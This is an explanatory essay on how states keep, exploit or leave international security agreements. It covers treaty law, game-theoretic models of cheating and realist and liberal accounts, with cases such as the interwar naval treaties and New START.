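# How states comply with, exploit or exit international security agreements when their interests diverge

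## Keeping, exploiting and leaving an agreement: the terms and the basic problem

International security agreements are deals in which states limit what they may do with weapons and other dangerous technologies, such as building, testing or deploying them, usually on condition that other states accept the same limits. The best known is the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most of the world's states promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. Others ban biological or chemical weapons outright, or cap the number of missiles that two rivals may hold. Security agreements are a small share of all treaties in effect, which Simmons (2010), in *Treaty Compliance and Violation*, put at some 3,000 among several states and 27,000 between two.

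No world government enforces international security agreements. A state signs one when the terms suit it, but keeping it can become more burdensome than the state expected when a rival grows stronger, a technology matures or a new government takes office. The three main families of international relations theory about what the state does next are realist, liberal and constructivist. Their explanations differ widely, but the debate between them concerns the same few concepts, the same law and the same simple model of why promises between rivals are hard to keep.

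### Compliance, effectiveness and depth

Compliance is conduct that matches what an agreement requires, whatever the reason for it. A state that never wanted nuclear weapons complies with the NPT without effort. Effectiveness is the change in conduct that the agreement causes. To measure it, an analyst has to estimate what the state would have done without the agreement, which is much harder than checking its behaviour against the text.

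The international whaling treaties show that states can comply with an agreement that barely changes their behavior. For most of their history, the treaties set total catch quotas at roughly the number of whales the industry wanted to catch anyway, according to Raustiala (2000), *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*. Compliance was nearly perfect, but the quotas changed almost nothing. Compliance may also have been lower than it looked, because evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had systematically falsified its catch data.

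A rule can also change behavior when hardly anyone obeys it to the letter. Most American drivers exceed the speed limit on freeways, but Raustiala argues that they still drive more slowly than they would with no limit. A compliance rate alone, high or low, is therefore weak evidence about whether an agreement works.

The whaling quotas lacked depth, meaning how far an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) introduced this sense of the term in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, where they compared states to school orchestras. An orchestra that makes few mistakes may be very good, or it may have picked easy music. States likewise pick the treaties they sign, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to be broken repeatedly. Depth also makes an agreement harder to keep. In the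 paper's model of two states cutting tariffs, deeper cuts bring larger benefits to both sides, but the gain from cheating grows faster.

### Four responses when interests shift

A state that regrets signing an agreement of some depth can still comply and accept the disadvantages. This response is the hardest to observe because, from outside, it looks the same as compliance by a state that never wanted to do anything else.

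A state can violate an agreement in secret, benefiting from the other side's restraint while abandoning its own. The Soviet Union did this under the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. When anthrax killed at least 64 people in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, the government blamed infected meat. In 1992, President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the anthrax had leaked from a weapons facility and that the country had run a biological weapons programme in breach of the convention. The case appears in *Assessing Compliance with Arms Control Treaties* (2007), by a group of arms-control specialists who met at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP).

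A state can exploit an agreement by using an exception, a gap or a permissive reading to escape the agreement's purpose while claiming to respect its text. An exception, or escape clause, permits conduct in stated circumstances that the agreement otherwise forbids. In the 1980s the Reagan administration replaced the traditional "narrow" interpretation of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, a 1972 US–Soviet pact restricting missile defences, with a "broad" one that allowed more. Serious disputes followed until the Clinton administration returned to the narrow interpretation. Whether this counts as exploitation depends on which reading was right, and that is usually the point in dispute. The GCSP specialists thought that a reading chosen for purely political reasons "may well amount to a breach", so there is no sharp border between exploiting a treaty and violating it.

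States can also disagree in good faith about what an agreement prohibits. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which left underground nuclear tests legal, used "debris" in its English text and "osadki" in its Russian text. Both texts were equally authentic, but the two words differ slightly in meaning, so the parties argued over whether Soviet underground explosions broke the treaty if only radioactive gas drifted across the border.

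Finally, the state can leave, openly ending its obligations by withdrawing, suspending or letting the agreement lapse. The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002 and from a treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, as the journal note *United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* recounts. Russia announced in 2023 that it was suspending New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic nuclear arsenals, which had a fixed end date of 5 February 2026. An exit breaches a treaty only if it ignores the treaty's own terms.

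Unintentional failures to comply fit none of these descriptions. For example, a government may miss a deadline for destroying weapons because of circumstances beyond its control.

### The law that governs keeping and leaving

The legal difference between leaving an agreement and breaching it comes mostly from the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since January 1980. LegaCarta's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a guide from the International Trade Centre, describes the convention as a codification of customary law, the rules that bind states through settled practice. The convention's rules can therefore matter even to states that never joined it.

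Under Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty in force binds its parties, and their basic duty is to perform it in good faith. Under Article 27, a state cannot use its domestic law to justify failing to do so.

Article 31 of the Convention requires parties to interpret a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. They must also take into account any later agreement between them on what it means, and any later practice that establishes such agreement. A state may try to exploit a treaty through a reading that fits the words but defeats the purpose. Such a reading is legally weak, but often no court will correct it. For most disputes about ending or suspending a treaty, the Convention provides a conciliation commission whose report is not binding.

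Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party may withdraw as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. If the treaty has no withdrawal clause, under Article 56 a party is presumed to have no right to withdraw unless it shows that the parties meant to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies such a right. Even then, it must give twelve months' notice.

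Article 60 covers responses to a "material" breach by another party, which means either a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not permit or the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. In a two-party treaty, the injured side may invoke the breach to terminate the treaty or to suspend all or part of it. In a treaty with many parties, the others can do the same by unanimous agreement, and a party that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. If the treaty is one in which a material breach by one party radically changes the position of every other party, any innocent party may suspend its own performance without the others' agreement. A disarmament treaty fits that description well, because one member's secret arming makes restraint dangerous for all its neighbours.

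Article 62 allows a state to withdraw from or suspend a treaty because of a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations still to be performed. A state cannot rely on a change caused by its own breach. Russia relied partly on Article 62 when it suspended New START. Johnson (2025), in *Sealing Pandora's Box*, notes that the treaty contained a withdrawal clause but no provision for suspension, and that the United States regarded the suspension as illegal.

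Under Article 65, a state that invokes any of these grounds must notify the other parties in writing, give its reasons, and normally wait at least three months for objections. If another party objects, the parties must seek a peaceful settlement.

All of this applies only to treaties, which the Convention defines as written agreements between states "governed by international law", whatever their title. A political commitment is a promise between states that they don't intend to be legally binding. A government can drop one without notice, stated reasons or a legal ground, and the other states have no treaty to suspend in response. Kartchner and Pitman, writing about US arms control, attributed the growing interest in non-binding measures to treaties stuck in ratification and a wish for more flexibility.

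States also honour some agreements that are not legally binding. Under the Vienna Documents, European states and their partners tell one another about matters such as military exercises. These documents create only political commitments, but the GCSP specialists judged that compliance with such arrangements can be as good as with a treaty, mainly because the participants are neighbours or like-minded. The usual argument for a treaty is that breaking one does more damage to a state's reputation, since the violator shows contempt for law in general as well as for the particular rule. Simmons points out that this holds only if people take legal promises more seriously than other promises. She cites survey experiments by the political scientist Michael Tomz in which respondents were much more likely to oppose a policy once they learned that it violated international law. This is some evidence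 that people do, though she adds that survey opinions do not translate easily into pressure on a government.

### The supreme-interests clause

Arms control treaties commonly include a standard withdrawal clause, so the restrictive default in Article 56 does not apply. This supreme-interests clause lets a party leave if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject matter have jeopardised its supreme interests. The ABM Treaty's clause, which a US Department of Justice memorandum (2009) reproduces, appeared beside a sentence making the treaty unlimited in duration, a typical combination.

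The formula dates from the Moscow negotiations on the Partial Test Ban Treaty. In *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)*, Bunn and Timerbaev (2005), who both helped negotiate the NPT, write that the American and British draft listed specific grounds for leaving, including a violation by another party and nuclear tests by a state outside the treaty. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, wanted a general right based on national sovereignty and opposed any wording that hinted at China, which was expected to test. The two sides compromised on "extraordinary events". In their study of the NPT's negotiating history, Nielsen and Simpson (2004) show that its drafters used the 1963 clause as their model.

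By its wording, the clause lets the departing state judge whether events are extraordinary enough, since it may leave "if it decides" that they are. *Interpreting the Withdrawal Clause in Arms Control Treaties* includes the view of Professor Schwelb, a legal scholar, that each state interprets the clause for itself but must decide in good faith. Bunn and Timerbaev go further, arguing that the NPT requires a statement of reasons so that the other parties and the UN Security Council can judge whether those reasons are adequate. At a 2005 conference, the United States argued instead that parties have a "sovereign right" to withdraw, apparently for any reason. The two negotiators' reading fits the text better, because the treaty would hardly attach conditions to an unconditional right. But the clause gives no one the power to refuse a withdrawal. The Security Council can act only if it treats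 the departure as a threat to peace, and any of its five permanent members can veto that.

The requirements on notice and reasons have grown since 1963. The original clause, which the UK Parliament (1963) printed in its record, did not require a state to give reasons. The later versions in the table come from the NPT, the text of the Chemical Weapons Convention on a US Department of State site, and *Article IX*, an official commentary on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty hosted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

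| Treaty | Notice due | Who must receive it | Must the state give reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) | 3 months | All other parties | No |
| NPT (1968) | 3 months | All other parties and the UN Security Council | Yes |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | 90 days | All other parties, the treaty's Executive Council, its depositary and the Security Council | Yes |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) | 6 months | The same four recipients | Yes |

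### The basic problem as a game

A small game is the easiest way to see why states might not do what the law requires of them. Two rivals, A and B, have agreed to limit a weapon. Each chooses once whether to comply or violate, without seeing the other's choice. The numbers represent how good each outcome is for each state, with A's payoff first.

| | B complies | B violates |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
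| **A violates** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B complies, A gets 3 by complying and 5 by violating. If B violates, A gets 0 by complying and 1 by violating. A does better by violating whatever B does, and because the game is symmetrical, the same is true for B. Both therefore violate and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had complied. Game theorists call this structure a prisoner's dilemma.

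A has a reason to violate whether it fears that B will violate or trusts B to comply. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will comply. Complying is then worth 3*p* to A on average, and violating is worth 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*. Violating is therefore better by 1 + *p*, which is positive for every value of *p* and largest when A is certain that B will comply.

States still sign because 3 is better than 1, and each government may intend to keep its promise when it makes it. Simmons describes the difficulty as one of preferences that change over time, so that a promise that is rational to make now may be rational to break later. The order of the payoffs matters more than the exact figures, and that order depends on the agreement's depth. Under an agreement as shallow as the whaling quotas, a violator gains almost nothing, so the 5 falls to 3 or below and the dilemma disappears,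 but the agreement then has little purpose. The game also leaves out a good deal, most importantly that states usually meet again.

It also leaves out time, which in security matters heavily affects the violator's 5 and the victim's 0. Breakout is a fast move from compliance to a forbidden capability, before others can respond. If B can detect A's move and match it quickly, A's advantage is brief and both sides move towards 1 each. If B cannot, A may gain a lasting advantage. Breakout need not begin with a violation. A state can prepare as far as the treaty allows, give its three months' notice and then race to build the weapon. The notice protects the others only if they can respond before the weapon is ready. Realists, liberals and constructivists disagree about what, if anything, leads a state to comply when it would gain more by violating the agreement.

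## The realist view: states keep agreements that suit their power and interests

Realists explain world politics mainly by the distribution of power among states, and they doubt that anything but self-interest will hold a state to a promise about weapons. In their view, a government complies while an agreement suits it and finds a way out when it does not. The American political scientist John Mearsheimer gives the bluntest statement of this view in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994). He defines institutions as the rules that states negotiate for how to cooperate and compete, which covers arms control treaties as well as alliances such as NATO. He concludes that they have "minimal influence on state behavior".

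### Agreements as reflections of power

Mearsheimer starts from five assumptions. No authority stands above states, every state has some ability to attack others, and no state can be certain what another intends. States want above all to survive, and they think strategically about how to do so, though they sometimes miscalculate. None of these assumptions alone makes a state aggressive, but he argues that together they lead each state to fear the others, rely on itself and seek more military power than its rivals have. Other realists think that states only want to preserve the existing balance of power, but they too expect governments to watch their relative power closely.

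In the realist view, rivals can still cooperate, and Mearsheimer cites the Cold War arms control agreements as examples. A deal has to roughly match the distribution of power and ease each side's fear that the other will cheat. That fear is greater in military matters than in trade, because a state cheated on tariffs loses money and can retaliate the next year, while a state cheated on weapons may lose a war.

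Mearsheimer argues that the strongest states write international rules to keep or enlarge their share of power, and that the rules themselves have little effect on how states behave. He grants that NATO helped to prevent a third world war, but he treats it as an American tool for managing the Soviet threat and credits the balance between the superpowers with keeping Europe stable. His claim is hard to test because, when the rules and the balance of power push states in the same direction, compliance is evidence for both explanations.

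Mearsheimer's *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy* (2026) extends his argument to the past 226 years, describing great-power competition as endemic to the system of industrialised states. India's World, summarising the article, reports that the great powers changed over that time but security competition persisted. This persistence shows that no agreement has ended the competition, though agreements may still have changed its form or costs.

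Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner made a similar case about international law in *The Limits of International Law* (2005). They argued that much of what looks like compliance is a coincidence of interest, in which each state does what it would have done without the rule, like the NPT members that never wanted nuclear weapons. In other cases a strong state coerces a weak one, as the victors of the 1991 Gulf War did when they made Iraq accept disarmament. Goldsmith and Posner also allowed that states sometimes coordinate on a convenient rule, or cooperate because they expect to deal with each other again, though they doubted that cooperation of the latter kind could hold among many states at once. Their theory is looser than Mearsheimer's because it leaves open what a state's interests are, but it too denies that a sense of legal obligation by itself leads states to comply.

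### Relative gains

Joseph Grieco, a political scientist at Duke University, argued in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) that liberal theorists had misunderstood how the lack of a higher authority discourages states from cooperating. He said they had overlooked relative gains, meaning what a state gains compared with its rival. Even if perfect monitoring ruled out cheating, a state might turn down a deal that would benefit both sides, because its rival would gain more and could later turn that advantage into military strength.

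Grieco put this in a formula, which Knowt's *Anarchy and Cooperation Among Nations*, a set of study notes, reproduces:

U = V − k(W − V)

In the formula U = V − k(W − V), U is what the agreement is worth to a state, V is the state's own gain and W is its rival's. The coefficient k, which is always above zero, measures how sensitive the state is to the gap between the two gains. If V = 3 and W = 5, the gap is 2 and U = 3 − 2k. The agreement is then worth 2 at k = 0.5 and −1 at k = 2. If having no agreement is worth 0, the state refuses whenever k is above 1.5, even though it would gain 3 by accepting.

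The rival's U is 5 + 2k, so it wants the deal at any k and would still want it after giving up some of its gain. If the rival transfers an amount *t* to the first state, the first state gains 3 + *t* and the rival gains 5 − *t*. If k = 2 for both, U becomes −1 + 5*t* for the first state and 9 − 5*t* for the rival, and any transfer between 0.2 and 1.8 leaves both better off than no deal. If k = 10 for both, the transfer has to lie between about 0.81 and 1.19. States with a strong concern for relative gains can therefore still reach an agreement if they can adjust the terms, but the split has to be close to even. Such a split is hard to arrange with weapons, because they come in large units and two governments seldom value them alike.

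The same formula makes cheating more tempting. In the earlier game between two rivals, a lone violator got 5 and its victim got 0. With k = 1, the violator's payoff rises to 10 and the victim's falls to −5. If both comply, each still gets 3 because their payoffs are equal.

Much therefore depends on what determines k. Robert Powell argued that relative gains matter little when military technology makes aggression so costly that the use of force is no longer at issue. Mearsheimer accepted this as a realist argument because it does not involve institutions. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, a 1993 exchange with Powell and Snidal, Grieco called Powell's model constructive but said that it left out other reasons for a state to care about the gap in gains.

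Mearsheimer's evidence that states care about relative gains comes from trade and technology. Stephen Krasner found that states negotiating over international communications worried little about cheating and a great deal about who gained more. Grieco found much the same in American and European efforts to carry out agreements on non-tariff trade barriers, as did Michael Mastanduno in US policy towards Japan on a fighter aircraft, satellites and high-definition television. Most of these states were allies, so the findings show that governments compare gains even when they have little to fear from each other, but are weak evidence that fear of attack is the cause. Powell made this objection about trade talks between the United States and Europe, and Mearsheimer agreed.

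### Why a rising state's promise is unreliable

An agreement can also fail when both governments are sincere and the terms are fair at signing. Suppose A is ahead today but B's economy is growing faster. The table shows each side's payoffs now and later, with A's first.

| | Now | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the limit | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Open arms race | 2, 1 | 0, 4 |

B will keep the limit now, because 3 is better than 1, and abandon it later, because 4 is better than 3. A can foresee this. If A signs, it gets 3 now and 0 later, for a total of 3. If it refuses and builds while it is ahead, it gets 2 now and, if building preserves its lead, 2 again later, for a total of 4. A therefore refuses, although a lasting agreement would have given each side 6.

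Even if B is sincere, it cannot guarantee how it will act once it is stronger. Mearsheimer adds that intentions may change as quickly as capabilities, so a state can be benign one day and malign the next. A might still accept a short agreement, or one that slows B's buildup of the weapon it covers. By this reasoning, an agreement of unlimited duration is safest between states that expect their relative power to stay roughly the same.

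### Gray's paradox and its recent restatements

The strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail* (1992) that the hostility that makes states want arms control also makes it fail. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, quotes Gray's remark that arms control "works best when needed least". The United States could easily agree on arms limits with Britain or France, for example, but has no need for such limits.

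David Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official, is vice president of the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank. He applies Gray's argument to China and Russia. In his view, the United States wants to preserve the existing international order, while China and Russia want to replace it and are building up their nuclear forces to do so. He concludes that they will not accept limits that matter. He would keep talking to both governments, partly to learn about their forces, but expects the talks to expose more disagreements than they settle.

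In August 2026 the institute published a longer version of the case, *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge 2026), which argues that hostile states use treaties to restrain the American programmes that worry them most and ignore terms that become inconvenient. Dodge writes that leaders of democracies are slow to respond because they have staked their reputations on the agreement and do not want to tell voters that they are less safe. She proposes attaching a "red team" of sceptics to every American negotiation and having Congress demand that the administration say in advance how it will respond to violations. Without such changes, she thinks, the United States and its allies would be better off with no arms control.

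Both writers advocate American nuclear modernisation, and they go further than Mearsheimer, who treats the superpowers' agreements as ordinary realist bargains. Dodge attributes to Gray the view that arms control is either impossible or unimportant. Gray's defenders can answer that the superpowers' agreements changed little. But in the form Dodge gives it, the claim is almost impossible to refute, because any treaty that enemies sign and keep would count as unimportant.

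Dodge's account of the United States is also hard to reconcile with realism. She complains that Washington has kept to the terms of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty since the 1990s even though the Senate rejected it, and she believes the country lost much of its skill in developing warheads by doing so. A realist might reply that the restraint served American interests. If Dodge is right that it did not, the most powerful state in the world accepted a limit that harmed its interests for decades, with no one forcing it to. Mearsheimer's five assumptions do not distinguish between democracies and dictatorships, so they do not explain the difference in compliance that her argument depends on.

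### The naval treaties of 1922 to 1936

Dodge's evidence includes the naval treaties between the world wars, which come close to a model case for realists. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were planning battleships that would strain their budgets. In February 1922 they signed the Washington Naval Treaty with France and Italy. It capped the total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) at 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan and 175,000 each for France and Italy. It also limited each new battleship to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns, and halted nearly all battleship construction for ten years.

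Japan had wanted 70 per cent of the American total and settled for 60. American codebreakers had read Tokyo's instructions to its delegates and knew that it would go that low. In return for accepting less, Japan got a promise from the United States and Britain not to add fortifications on many of their Pacific islands, which made it safer in its home waters than the ratio alone would have. Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister who led the Japanese delegation, reasoned that Japan could not win a building race against American industry. Without a limit, the gap would probably have been wider, so even an unequal limit was a good bargain for Japan in relative terms.

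The signatories kept the battleship limits fairly well. They scrapped or cancelled dozens of ships, and the London Naval Treaty of 1930 extended the building halt to the end of 1936. They were less restrained with cruisers. The Washington treaty limited a cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but set no limit on numbers, so the navies exploited the gap, without breaking any rule, by competing to build cruisers of about that size. The London treaty closed the gap for the United States, Britain and Japan, but France and Italy did not accept its cruiser limits. Japan and Italy also cheated by building several heavy cruisers that exceeded 10,000 tons.

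Dodge describes much larger cheating, writing that Japan and Germany built significantly more tonnage than the Washington agreements permitted, with very few consequences. But Germany was not a party to those agreements. Its limits came from the Treaty of Versailles and then from a 1935 agreement with Britain. Japan broke the rules on ship size, but it escaped the battleship ratio by lawfully leaving the treaty.

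The Washington treaty was to run until at least the end of 1936, and any party could end it for everyone by giving two years' notice. Japan demanded equality with the two largest navies, failed to get it and gave notice on 29 December 1934. It walked out of a further conference in London in January 1936, and the limits expired that December. During the notice period, Japanese designers worked on the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons, and the navy began building it in 1937. The United States, Britain and France signed a weaker treaty in March 1936. It still limited the size of ships but dropped the cap on total tonnage, and it let the parties build larger ships if countries outside it did.

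Much of this fits the realist account. The ratios reflected relative power, states complied while doing so required little sacrifice, and Japan left when it wanted a larger fleet. The timing of the exit fits less well. American industry still far outweighed Japan's in 1934, so Kato's argument for staying was about as strong as it had been in 1922. By then, Japan's army had seized Manchuria, and naval officers hostile to the treaties had forced many of the treaties' supporters out of senior posts. The United States had also begun to build up to its treaty limits after years of staying below them. A realist can count the American build-up as a shift in power and Japan's expansion in China as a source of new interests. But those interests changed largely because of Japanese politics, which a theory based on the distribution of power does not explain.

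### What realists predict

In *Why States Follow the Rules*, Kreps and Arend (2006) derive predictions about compliance from structural realism, the branch of realism to which Mearsheimer's work belongs. On this view, states may sign and ratify a treaty for appearance's sake, but they will stop following it when it becomes inconvenient. Compliance should be lowest where rules restrict a state's ability to defend itself, for example by limiting weapons tests, and it should fall when interests change. The table extends this logic to exceptions and exit, and lists an observation that would count against each prediction.

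| Choice | What realists expect | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | States comply where the rule costs little or where a stronger state enforces it | A state keeps a costly limit for years though no one could punish it for breaking it |
| Secret violation | States cheat where the military gain is large and detection is slow | A state passes up a valuable violation that it could have hidden |
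| Exceptions | Strong states write broad exceptions for themselves and interpret them as they like | A strong state accepts an unfavourable reading on a matter it cares about |
| Exit | States leave when power or threats shift, and observe the notice period only if waiting is cheap | A state stays in after the agreement has turned against its interests |

Kreps and Arend compared the predictions of realism and rival theories with the conduct of nineteen global and regional powers under four treaties, including the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and the ban on landmines. They concluded that no traditional theory predicts adherence by itself. A state's position in the international system mattered a good deal, as realists would expect, but so did how far the treaty intruded on sovereignty, how it was verified and enforced, and how much moral weight it carried. Their evidence on motives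 is limited because they relied on the reasons governments gave, and governments acting from self-interest have an incentive to claim nobler motives.

### Why negotiate rules that do not bind?

Liberal critics asked why governments spend so much time and money on institutions if institutions matter so little. Replying to Mearsheimer, Ruggie (1995) wrote that American policymakers after 1945 were certainly managing the balance of power, but also had institutional aims for the United Nations, NATO and European unification. He added that they pursued these aims despite the objections of realists at the time.

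Mearsheimer's explanation is that American policymakers dislike realism and find belief in institutions more appealing. This is not very convincing. It implies that the strongest state acted on a mistake for half a century, in a system where realists think such mistakes are dangerous. It also does not explain why the Soviet Union, which had no liberal illusions, argued over the wording of the withdrawal clause in the 1963 test ban.

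Realists have a better reply in their own theory. If states care about relative gains, small differences in the terms matter, and governments will bargain hard over them for as long as they expect the underlying balance to last. Kreps and Arend describe Grieco's suggestion that weaker states also join institutions to gain a voice in what stronger ones do. This may give them some influence even if the rules never restrain a great power on a vital matter.

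But this reply partly supports the critics, because Japan's struggle for 70 per cent instead of 60 made sense only if its government expected the ratio to limit what the navies built for years afterwards, even when one of them would have preferred to build more. Mearsheimer allows for some effect of this kind when he writes that institutions matter "only on the margins", but he gives no way to measure how large it is.

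## The liberal view: reciprocity, information and domestic politics hold states to agreements

Liberal theorists agree with realists that no higher authority enforces treaties, and most of them also assume that governments pursue their own interests, but they think agreements can still constrain states. In *The Promise of International Law*, a review of Goldsmith and Posner's sceptical book, Guzman (2006) accepted the book's picture of selfish, rational states but argued that law can still constrain them in important ways. He also pointed out that Goldsmith and Posner had left any preference for obeying the law out of their model, so they could not present its absence as a finding.

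Liberals fall into two groups. Institutionalists, led by the American political scientist Robert Keohane, study dealings between governments and argue that agreements make cheating easier to detect and more damaging to the state that cheats. Domestic-politics liberals, such as Andrew Moravcsik, study politics within each state, where voters, courts, legislatures and companies may have their own reasons to want the government to keep its word.

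### Why repetition can make a promise worth keeping

In the one-shot game between two rivals, each side did better by violating the agreement, whatever the other did. That can change if they expect to play again. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), the political scientist Robert Axelrod described two tournaments in which computer programs submitted by entrants played the game against one another many times. Tit for tat won both. It complies in the first round and then copies the other player's last move, so it needs no trust or goodwill. But it sustains cooperation only if both players care enough about later rounds, whose influence on present choices Axelrod called the shadow of the future.

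How much a government must value the future to keep complying depends on the payoffs. Let the discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight a government gives to a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now. It is low if the government is impatient or thinks the relationship may soon end. Suppose each state follows the grim trigger strategy, which means it complies until it catches the other violating and always violates after that. In each round, a state receives T = 5 (the temptation) if it violates while the other complies, R = 3 (the reward) if both comply, and P = 1 (the punishment) if both violate.

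A state that always complies gets 3 in every round, worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. A state that violates gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Complying is at least as good when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 0.5. The general threshold is (T − R)/(T − P). A government that values the next round at least half as much as this one will keep the agreement out of self-interest, provided it believes the other side will retaliate.

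So far the victim has answered cheating in the very next round. Suppose instead that the violator collects 5 in each of n rounds before the other side responds. The condition becomes

δⁿ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 0.5

The table shows the lowest δ that meets this condition. The last column applies Grieco's formula for relative gains with k = 1. A lone violator then gets 10 instead of 5, which raises the threshold for δⁿ to 7/9.

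| Rounds before the other side responds (n) | Lowest δ, own gains only | Lowest δ, with relative gains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| 8 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

Fast detection therefore substitutes for patience. If each round lasts a year, a government with δ = 0.9 will refrain from a violation it could get away with for six years, but will be tempted at seven. If it also cares about relative gains, that limit falls from six years to two. Realists are right that concern for relative gains makes agreements harder to keep, but in this model good enough monitoring can make up for it.

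*Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) derives a condition of the same form for a continuous-time game. Its "detection lag" includes both the time a state needs to notice a violation and the time it needs to respond. A government that discovers a violation within a month and then argues for three years about what to do has a lag of more than three years.

His model also shows why lopsided agreements are fragile. The state with the worse terms gets less from mutual compliance, so it has more to gain by cheating. It will accept such terms only if having no agreement would hurt it badly, as was the case for Japan when it signed the Washington Naval Treaty.

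### What a written agreement adds

Two rivals can practise reciprocity without a treaty, but Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that institutions make it work better. Simmons cites his view that governments comply because they worry about their reputations, retaliation and the precedent a violation would set. A written agreement defines what counts as a violation, so each side knows when to retaliate. Inspections and data exchanges help each side detect violations sooner. Regular meetings give governments reason to expect further dealings, and linking the agreement to other issues, such as trade or aid, means a violator risks losing more than the agreement itself.

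An agreement can also be worth keeping for the information it provides, even when the other side cheats. Egel and Vaynman (2021) cite the Open Skies Treaty in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*. The treaty let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. The United States had complained about Russian compliance since at least 2010, but the flights still gave it critical information about Russian activity in Ukraine in 2014. It could share this information with allies, or use it in a public dispute, without exposing its intelligence sources. It lost these benefits when it left the treaty in 2020.

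The grim trigger poorly describes how governments behave in such cases. When the Soviet Union began building a radar at Krasnoyarsk in breach of the ABM Treaty, many Americans wanted to leave the treaty. The United States stayed in, pressed the complaint until Moscow addressed it in 1989, and meanwhile negotiated the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Egel and Vaynman conclude that most violations call for a proportionate response within the agreement. Ending an agreement also deprives the injured side of its benefits, so a smaller penalty may be a more believable threat.

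Retaliation is harder to aim when an agreement has many members. If one member arms in secret and another arms in reply, neighbours that kept their promises also suffer. Goldsmith and Posner doubted that treaties could solve such problems. Guzman answered with the example of the world trade system, in which a government will lower a tariff for one country without an equal concession in return, as long as it gains overall from what the other members concede. This is a good counterexample to a general claim about large groups, but it is less relevant to weapons. A government can raise tariffs against a single offender, but a missile it builds to deter one neighbour may threaten the rest.

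### How much a reputation is worth

Guzman traced compliance to "reputation, reciprocity, and retaliation" in *Opening Comments on How International Law Works* (Opinio Juris, 2008), a blog post introducing his book. Reciprocity means that the other parties respond to a violation by no longer complying themselves, and retaliation means that they impose a further penalty. Reputation matters because they treat a state's record on its legal promises as evidence of what it will do next. A state that breaks its word may have to offer more, or accept closer inspection, to get its next agreement.

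Guzman gave reputation the largest role in holding states to agreements, particularly those with many members. Sanctions also hurt the state that imposes them, so each member would rather leave them to another. But every member can think less of a violator at the same time without hurting itself.

Brewster (2009), in *The limits of reputation on compliance*, objected that the reputation belongs to the state, while the decision to comply belongs to a government that may soon be out of office. In the repeated game, a government that has m years left in office, values each of them equally and cares about nothing afterwards gets 3m from complying. If it cheats for n years before the other side responds, it gets 5n + (m − n), which is larger whenever n is more than half of m. A government with four years left would therefore gain from any violation that went unanswered for more than two. Real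 leaders usually care somewhat about their party and their place in history, but Brewster notes that parties also have to win the next election. A dictator who expects to rule for decades may value the state's reputation more than an elected leader does, but one who fears a coup may hardly value it at all.

Outsiders also have to decide what to infer from a violation. Brewster discusses the belief that the Bush administration damaged America's reputation by breaching the Geneva Conventions in its treatment of Guantanamo detainees. If foreign governments blamed that administration's own policy, a new president could repair the damage quickly. If they blamed American voters, the repair would take several elections. If they blamed the broad wartime powers of the presidency, it might take a constitutional change. In that last case the reputation would belong to the state itself, but a single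 president could do so little to change it that it would hardly affect his choices.

A bad record on one subject also does not always carry over to others. A newly elected Green party might keep environmental treaties more faithfully than its predecessor while breaking a trade agreement that restricts environmental rules. Guzman compared the effect of a violation to ripples that weaken with distance, but in this example the violation would make compliance elsewhere more likely. Brewster's most damaging point is that, without a way to measure reputational harm, a theorist can explain any act of compliance by assuming that the harm from a violation would have been great enough.

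These criticisms mostly treat reputation as a matter of which states get invited into future treaties. *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion*, an article in the Washington University Global Studies Law Review, proposes a penalty specific to security. It argues that after the Second World War states joined security institutions partly to signal restraint, so a state that breaks such a commitment signals that it lacks restraint, and other states would then regard it as dangerous. This penalty should be greatest for the agreements that realists think weakest, though it should be smaller for a state that other governments already regard as an enemy.

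### Why a long horizon can also delay agreement

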